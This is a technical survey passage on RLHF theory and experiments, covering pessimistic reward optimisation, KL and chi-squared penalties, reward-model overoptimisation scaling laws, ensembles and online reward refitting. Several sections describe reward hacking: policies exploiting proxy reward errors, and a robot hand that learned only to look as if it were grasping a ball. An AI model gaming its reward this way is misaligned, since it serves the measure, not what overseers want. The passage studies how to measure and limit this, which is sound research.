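$$\mathcal C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy. In the example, always answering A has a coefficient of $1/0.60\approx1.7$, and always answering C has a coefficient of 100. A higher coefficient means that it takes more comparisons to judge the policy.

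An algorithm that maximises the fitted reward might choose any policy that the model overrates. Its guarantees therefore usually depend on the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, which is 100 here. Researchers call this *all-policy coverage*. A *pessimistic* algorithm lowers each score according to how uncertain that score is. It needs only *single-policy coverage*, which means that if the data cover one good policy well, the algorithm finds a policy nearly as good. The relevant coefficient in the example is then 1.7.

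The earlier dataset of 50 pairs has about 23 comparisons of A with B and one of C with B. Suppose fitting stops with A's score at 1 and C's at 3, both measured relative to B. The standard error is about 0.47 for A's score and 4.7 for C's. Subtracting two standard errors leaves A at 0.06 and C at −6.4, so a pessimistic policy chooses A. It would choose A even if C's true score were 3, so pessimism makes the policy give up good responses that people have rarely compared.

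Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. They consider all weights $\theta$ that are statistically compatible with the comparisons and choose the policy whose worst value over this set is highest. When the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, the loss in true reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

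$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big)\Big\|$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $c$ depends on the size of the rewards. The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ records which feature differences people have compared, and $v$ is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. The last factor measures coverage. It is small if people often compared responses that differ in the features of the best policy's responses. It does not depend on how well the data cover bad policies.

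They also construct a case with four actions in which ordinary fitting fails for any number of comparisons:

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the last is between $a_2$ and $a_3$. In that last comparison, the labeller picks the worse action, $a_2$, about 27 percent of the time. When that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, so the greedy policy chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 point. More comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ cannot correct this, because both actions have the same value for the first feature. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.1, however large the dataset is.

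The pessimistic version's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, even though nobody compares $a_4$ with anything. Actions $a_3$ and $a_4$ differ in the same feature as $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the data accurately determine the gap between $a_3$ and $a_4$. The data can therefore cover a response that nobody has judged, as long as its features appear in other comparisons.

This guarantee doesn't carry over fully to neural networks. When the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that doesn't vanish however much data there is. They also note that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly for a network. One practical approximation subtracts an uncertainty score from the learned reward. Another averages several separately trained reward models, which reduces the errors specific to each but would not remove an error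 they all share, such as a preference for length learned from the same comparisons.

Whether pessimism is better depends on the standard used to judge it. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) cites a proof that in simple one-step problems, a greedy rule does as well as a pessimistic one when each is judged by its worst case over all problems. Pessimism has an advantage when the data cover a good policy. The same paper constructs a one-step problem with such coverage in which optimising the fitted reward fails even with a KL penalty. Its data are directly observed rewards, so the failure does not depend on using comparisons.

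Developers can also improve coverage directly by collecting comparisons closer to the policy's own responses. The bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has a separate term for the mismatch between the reward model's data and the policy's responses, which these comparisons can reduce. Labelling more comparisons can also improve the fit on the original data, but the theory gives no rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two uses.

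### Is the KL penalty pessimistic enough?

The KL penalty is the closest thing to pessimism in standard RLHF. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for using the penalty to keep the policy near the reward model's training data. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too weak to do this.

The amount of data a guarantee requires depends on the penalty's strength. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), guarantees without pessimism exist when the data cover only the reference policy well, but the number of samples they require can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. With pessimism and single-policy coverage, the number of samples grows only polynomially. The exponential comes from the form of the optimal policy. If learned scores span 3 points, the optimal policy can raise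 one answer's probability relative to another's by a factor of up to $e^3\approx20$ at $\beta=1$ and about 163,000 at $\beta=0.25$.

Huang and colleagues propose a penalty based on the $\chi^2$-divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient minus 1. If a policy always gives one answer, and that answer has probability $p$ under the reference policy, the KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$ and the coverage coefficient is $1/p$. When $p$ is one in a million, the KL divergence is only 13.8, while the coefficient is a million.

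Suppose we replace the KL penalty in the three-answer example with the $\chi^2$ penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\mathcal C^\pi-1)$ and keep the faulty score of 3 for C. At the best choice of $\beta$, about 0.63, the policy answers A 95 percent of the time and C 5 percent, compared with at most 73 percent for A under the KL penalty. Developers would still need to choose $\beta$ carefully, because with a very weak $\chi^2$ penalty the policy would answer C most of the time.

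Huang and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, χPO, that combines the two penalties and changes one line of DPO. They prove that it needs only single-policy coverage, without assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The guarantee requires the compared responses to come from the reference policy, which may not be true of the data used to train a published reward model.

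## How far a policy can be optimised against a learned reward

Worst-case bounds show that optimising a learned reward can go wrong, but they can't be used to work out when to stop. To find that point, researchers have to measure the true reward repeatedly as the policy moves away from the reference.

Most experiments do this with a gold reward model, which scores pairs of responses from the starting policy and labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Researchers fit a smaller reward model, the *proxy*, to these labels and optimise the policy against it. During optimisation they also record the gold score, which they treat as the true reward but don't use to train the policy.

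### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs and kept 10 percent of these for testing. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

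They optimised the policy in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This changes no parameters, but it does change the distribution of responses, and one can calculate the KL divergence exactly. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single sample $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$. If no scores tie, the divergence is

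$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n=60{,}000$.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call the second phase *overoptimisation*. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top response out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top response out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55.

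### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues described the average gold score as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, measured from the starting policy's score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=a/2b$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, which is zero when $\log d=a/b-1$. The peak is therefore at

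$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=e^{2(a/b-1)},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

The stationary point is a maximum because the second derivative, $-b/d$, is negative. The gold score falls back to its starting value when $\log d=a/b$, where the KL divergence is $e^2\approx7.4$ times its value at the peak. On the best-of-$n$ curve, this happens at 4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score peaked. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $a$ fitted all proxy sizes, and only $b$ fell as the proxy grew. Because $b$ appears in the exponent, a small decrease moves the peak a long way. With made-up values of $a=0.4$ and $b=0.15$, the gold score peaks at a gain of 0.79 and a KL divergence of 28. If a larger proxy lowers $b$ to 0.12, the peak gain rises to 1.24, at a divergence of 106.

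The evidence for the best-of-$n$ formula is unusually good because the team chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated successfully, but the team had already seen the runs used for that test. This second formula also can't hold very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

Both formulas use KL divergence, but PPO needed far more of it than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, because best-of-$n$ searches close to the starting policy while each PPO update starts from the last one. A safe KL divergence for one method therefore doesn't indicate what is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead.

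The team also varied the other parts of the set-up:

- **Comparisons.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times left the test loss at 0.684, against 0.693 for guessing, whereas 8,000 different comparisons brought it down to 0.655.
- **Policy size.** A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of the smaller policy.
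- **KL penalty.** A penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given divergence it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of gold score on average, however strongly responses are selected for proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data.

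*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still cites these curves as the standard result and calls them proof of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Experiments with one gold model and one set of prompts are too narrow to prove that, but the rise and fall has held up with other models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), for example, reproduced it using PPO with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy.

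### How much optimisation the comparisons support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They claim that the attainable gain in true reward grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence the policy may reach.

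Their theory uses a simplified model. There is a large pool of responses, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy picks among the possible answers without any information about their rewards, while the trained policy can use the comparisons. The gain over the reference policy is then at most

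$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, one using $K$ and the other using $M$. For the bound using $K$, the reward of the reference policy's choice is normally distributed, so by a standard inequality, a policy with divergence $K$ can raise the average reward by at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t>0$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

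The bound through $M$ follows from the number of responses compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are possible answers to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is $\mu$. The policy can do no better than to pick the best of the compared answers, and the expected maximum of $m$ such normally distributed rewards is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

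Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and gives the full ranking. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of these responses at random and picks the highest-ranked one. For large $M$ and $K$, the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound. The gain grows at the same rate with noisy labels, because ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win gives nearly the right order.

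The practical advice is to let the divergence $K$ grow in proportion to $\log M$. Since best-of-$n$ has a divergence of about $\log n-1$, the number of samples worth drawing grows somewhere between $\sqrt M$ and $M$. The theory describes how high the true reward peaks, but not why it falls afterwards. The proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward, but this is not guaranteed for a fitted network.

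### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. In some runs they always labelled the response to which the gold model gave the higher score as the winner. In others they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

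They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using two optimisation methods. One was best-of-$n$. The other reweighted the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any strength of optimisation. They then fitted a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ to these peaks, and did the same with three other functions of $M$. The table gives the share of variance that each function explains ($R^2$) in four of the ten settings.

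| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they are much less decisive between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, no test showed a significant difference, though $\log M$ fits slightly better under both methods when the labels are noisy. The paper's abstract gives an $R^2$ of 97 to 99 percent, but this applies only to noiseless labels, and $R^2$ is 95 to 96 percent with noisy ones.

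The two functions are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If we scale them to match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4 percent of the total rise. The difference would become clear only with far more data.

The returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40 percent. Raising it by another 40 percent would take about 63 billion comparisons. The gain in gold score may not rise by the same percentages, because the fitted formula also contains a constant.

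The datasets with more comparisons also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

The formula may also be inaccurate for RLHF. A gold model is a neural network, so its preferences may be easier for a similar proxy to learn than people's. Aouad and colleagues collected all comparisons in advance from one policy, so the formula doesn't cover developers who keep collecting labels during training. They also simulated the optimised policies by selecting and reweighting existing responses. Even a policy that always gave one of the 8,192 responses would have a divergence of only $\log 8{,}192\approx9$ from the sampled pool, and it could never write anything the reference policy had not written. A policy trained with PPO can diverge much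 further and find errors in the proxy that this test cannot reveal.

### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO has no proxy score for the policy to exploit during sampling, but Rafailov and colleagues still found the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a similar method called SLiC, each with seven values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

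As the KL divergence increased, this win rate first rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly did. Correcting for response length changed the curve but did not prevent the fall.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the result doesn't show that DPO follows the same law as PPO.

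A small example from the paper shows how a policy can drift without a separate reward model. Suppose there are three responses and two labels, one that ranks the first response above the second and one that ranks them the other way round. If the reference policy gives the first two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between them therefore has the same loss as one that gives each a tiny, equal probability and almost always produces the third response, which nobody has judged.

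The decline did not show up in standard training metrics either. Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. Developers using these methods therefore still need to judge samples from the policy.

### What ensembles achieve

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble (a group of separately trained reward models): the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies each method to made-up scores from five reward models.

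| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 6, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean gives a higher score to the response that one model overrates, while the other two rules give a higher score to the good one. No rule helps when all five models make the same mistake.

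*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one pessimistic formula, $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where the average is over the possible values of the reward $r$ and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The formula approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. The first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the rule in the last column when $\beta=1$.

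Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxy reward models. The proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the starting weights of their output layer and the order of the examples. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, they found no overoptimisation when they selected responses by the ensemble's lowest score or with a variance penalty, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Selecting by the mean score did lead to overoptimisation with these noisy labels. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones.

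With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it for the length of the runs without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Most of the benefit came from the first four members of the ensemble.

These ensembles need more computing resources than a single model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes them as too resource-intensive for online RLHF with large models. A lighter version gives one network several output layers. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, a network with three such layers reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. But output layers on a shared network may make the same errors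 more often than separate models do. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues used the second kind, so their success seems partly specific to their set-up.

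Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, quantify the effect of shared errors. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If the reward models' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to $0.6\sigma^2$, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to $0.505\sigma^2$. If the mean's errors have variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, selecting the best of $n$ responses overstates the true reward by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from a constant for each prompt. At this correlation, using five models instead of one lowers that limit by 23 percent, but the limit still grows with $n$.

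Disagreement between the members of an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates a response by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the response really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding such errors requires either outside evidence, such as an exact checker, or further assumptions. A gold model may share errors with the proxies, so some gold-model experiments could overstate how well ensembles work when people judge the responses.

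### Optimising the gold reward itself

If researchers optimise the policy directly against the gold model, the training reward is the true reward, so more selection cannot lower the expected gold score. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the limit from the number of comparisons disappears and only $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ remains. With normally distributed rewards, picking the best of 8,192 responses by their exact scores gains about $3.8\sigma$ on average, and drawing more responses always increases this average gain.

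An answer checker has the same property when the true reward is whatever the checker measures. That measure can still differ from what people want, and a gold model's score can too. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand trained on human feedback, which learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model that copied the labellers' judgements would have scored this as a success, and the experiment would have recorded no overoptimisation.

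## Updating the learned reward while the policy trains

The reward models in these experiments stayed fixed while the policy trained. Developers can also update the reward model during training. They sample from the current policy, ask people to compare the samples, refit the reward model and continue training the policy. This adds an outer loop in which the policy generates data for the next reward model as well as for its own updates. Training with an answer checker doesn't need this loop, because the checker isn't fitted to data.

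The three-answer example shows when new labels can correct a reward model. The learned reward is again right about A and B but gives C a score of 3 instead of 0. The table gives the expected number of comparisons between A and C in 50 pairs drawn from each policy.

| Policy that generates the pairs | Share of A | Share of C | A–C comparisons in 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 1% | 0.6 |
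| Trained with $\beta=0.5$ | 50% | 46% | 23 |
| Trained with $\beta=0.25$ | 2% | 98% | 1.9 |

The reference policy hardly ever produces A and C together, the pair that would reveal that C is overrated. At $\beta=0.5$ the policy produces this pair 23 times, and people pick A in about 17 of them. The refitted gap between A and C is then about $\ln(17/6)\approx1.04$, close to the true gap of 1. At $\beta=0.25$ nearly every pair contains C twice, so comparing the two answers gives the reward model no information. New labels are therefore most useful while the policy is still moving towards C.

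### Three processes at once

In the 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of short clips from the recorded trajectories and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward network to the comparisons collected so far.

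The first process sends trajectories to the second, the second sends comparisons to the third, and the third sends new reward parameters back to the first. The processes run asynchronously, so the policy can keep training while people watch clips. For Atari, the third process used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on recent behaviour carried enough weight in the fit.

The first comparisons have to come from an untrained policy. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from a policy with random parameters, and in Atari the first 500 did. The team fitted the Atari reward network to these 500 before starting reinforcement learning, because the policy might otherwise have learned bad behaviour from an untrained reward network and never unlearned it.

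After that, the team asked for labels less and less often. The labelling rate for Atari after $T$ frames was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\times10^6}{T+5\times10^6}$$

This schedule halves the labelling rate after 5 million frames and cuts it to a tenth after 45 million. Early labels give the policy a usable reward from the start, and later ones let the reward adapt to states the policy has only just reached. The schedule was only approximate with human contractors, who worked at uneven rates. The team suspected that the uneven pace sometimes concentrated the labels in a narrow range of states.

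There is little evidence that a falling rate helps. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared falling, constant and rising rates with the same total number of labels in *B-Pref*, a benchmark that replaces people with simulated labellers. In most environments, neither the falling nor the rising rate did much better than the constant one. The study used PEBBLE, a later algorithm that first trains the policy without any reward to visit as many different states as possible. Its first comparisons therefore already show varied behaviour, so the result may not apply to a policy that starts with random actions.

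Christiano and colleagues also chose which clips to show. They fitted three reward networks, each to a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs to get the reward. To choose queries, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions varied most. If the networks give the first clip of a pair a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of winning, a label will show which of them is wrong. If all three give it a 50 percent chance, they rate the clips about equally good, and the label will mostly reflect chance.

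This rule only roughly predicts how useful a label will be, and on some tasks it led to worse performance than random queries. Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs beat random choice on a simulated four-legged robot, even though more of the uncertain pairs were ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did no better than choosing at random.

### When all the queries come first

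To test whether the second loop was necessary, Christiano and colleagues did some runs with all the comparisons collected at the start of training. A program answered the queries by comparing the clips' true rewards, so there was no human error. On Atari these runs had 5,000 labels, compared with 5,500 in the standard version, too small a difference to explain much of any gap in performance.

The runs with only early queries performed poorly. The reward network had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

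A policy that moves at random in Pong usually misses the ball. The early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones, so the reward model had little chance to learn that winning a point is good. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training. The case for doing so is weaker with language models, because a reference policy that already writes decent answers gives the reward model a much better first dataset than random play does.

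### A reward that changes during training

The drawback of the second loop is that the policy has to maximise a reward that keeps changing, known as a *non-stationary* reward. Refitting the reward model can shift the reward's zero point even when every predicted preference stays the same, so Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

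Stored experience is a larger problem. Policy-gradient methods discard each batch soon after using it, so the current reward network has scored nearly all their data. They therefore suit a changing reward, and the team used one for the games and another for the robots. *Off-policy* methods keep old experience in a buffer and reuse it many times, which reduces the number of environment interactions needed. After a refit, however, the buffer contains scores from several reward functions. An action that earned 0.8 under an old version might earn −0.2 under the current one.

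PEBBLE keeps stored rewards up to date by recomputing all of them each time the reward network changes. This needs no new labels or interactions, because the network can score any stored state and action. Recomputing a known reward would give the same values, so a standard buffer never needs relabelling. In tests by Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE beat a PPO version of the 2017 method in most environments, and by a wide margin on tasks with a robot arm. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, because the two methods also use different reinforcement learning algorithms.

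A changing reward also requires the policy to keep exploring. If the policy has settled on one behaviour by the time a refit favours another, it may never try the better one. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which relies on small steps to keep the policy varied. They judged that this might not be enough with a changing reward, so they added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. This bonus was the only setting they adjusted from standard reinforcement learning. Its coefficient was 0.001 on one robot task and 0.01 on the others.

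In the three-answer example, A has a probability of only 2 percent once the policy gives C 98 percent. If the reward is corrected at that point, the expected gradient on A's logit under the true reward is 0.019, compared with 0.24 for the reference policy. The policy therefore recovers about 12 times more slowly at first than it would have learned if the reward had been correct from the start.

### Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

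The 2017 method chooses its queries by a rule of thumb. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives a version with a guarantee, which places an interface between a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and the people who compare trajectories. The algorithm queries the interface for a trajectory's reward, as it would query an ordinary environment, and receives a number.

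The interface keeps a set $\mathcal B$ of all the reward functions that are still compatible with people's answers. It also keeps one trajectory $\tau_0$ from a random policy as a fixed point of comparison. When the algorithm submits a new trajectory $\tau$, the interface checks whether

$$\max_{r,r'\in\mathcal B}\Big[\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)\big)-\big(r'(\tau)-r'(\tau_0)\big)\Big]<2\epsilon_0$$

If this holds, all the plausible rewards nearly agree on how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau_0$, and the interface returns the reward gap given by any one of them. Otherwise, it collects $m$ comparisons of $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ and converts the share of wins into a reward gap. It then removes from $\mathcal B$ the reward functions that fit the measured gaps badly.

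The numbers it returns contain small errors, so the algorithm on top has to be robust. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm $g(\epsilon)$-robust if it still finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best when every reward is off by up to $g(\epsilon)$. They show that this is a mild requirement. Their Theorem 4 states that such an algorithm then needs exactly as many samples from the environment as it would with a known reward. The number of comparisons is at most of order

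$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\epsilon)^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures how hard it is to identify the reward function among the candidates, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. The size of the environment's exploration problem does not appear. If two environments have equally complex rewards, but reaching the good states takes far longer in one of them, the bound on comparisons is the same for both.

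More directly, developers could ask people about every sample, but the labelling work would grow with the length of training, and the policy would have to wait for answers at every step. Alternatively, developers could learn the whole reward before training the policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues point out that without a good existing dataset, collecting suitable trajectories for this is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. The failure of some Pong agents to learn to score is consistent with this argument.

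The number of comparisons can be large even if it doesn't grow with the number of samples. For an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, one standard algorithm needs about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and the interface needs about $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons, which is larger by a factor of $SA/(H\alpha^2)$. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and a slope $\alpha$ of 0.25, the factor is 1,600. These are upper bounds, and the paper also gives a more specialised algorithm with a smaller one, but they don't show that a few human comparisons would be enough.

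### What the guarantee assumes

The result assumes *realisability*, meaning that the true reward is among the candidates in $\mathcal B$ at the start. The *link function* $\sigma$ gives the probability that people prefer one trajectory to another, given the gap between their rewards. The result also assumes that $\sigma$ is known and that its slope is at least $\alpha>0$ over the whole range of possible gaps.

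Wang and colleagues state two impossibility results to show why the second assumption matters. If the link function is unknown, the comparisons may not determine the best policy, even when there are only two candidate functions. The same can happen with a known link function if its slope has no positive lower bound, as when people always choose the better trajectory.

A choice between a safe and a risky action illustrates both results. The safe action always leads to a middling outcome. The risky one leads to the best outcome 70 percent of the time and to the worst otherwise. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the risky action is worth 0.7 on average, so the safe action is better only if the middling outcome is worth more than 0.7.

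People who never make mistakes will always prefer the best outcome to the middling one and the middling one to the worst, whether the middling outcome is worth 0.6 or 0.8, so no number of comparisons can show which value is right. Noisy answers contain more information, because people disagree more often about small gaps than about large ones. Suppose they prefer best to middling 60 percent of the time, middling to worst 70 percent, and best to worst 78 percent. If the link function is logistic, the gaps are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.25, so the middling outcome is worth about 0.68 and the risky action is slightly better. But other increasing link functions fit the same percentages with a value of 0.8.

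The problem comes from averaging over uncertain outcomes. When a language model answers one prompt at a time without a KL penalty, a ranking of the responses is enough, because the optimal policy simply picks the best one. With a KL penalty, the size of the reward gaps between responses matters again.

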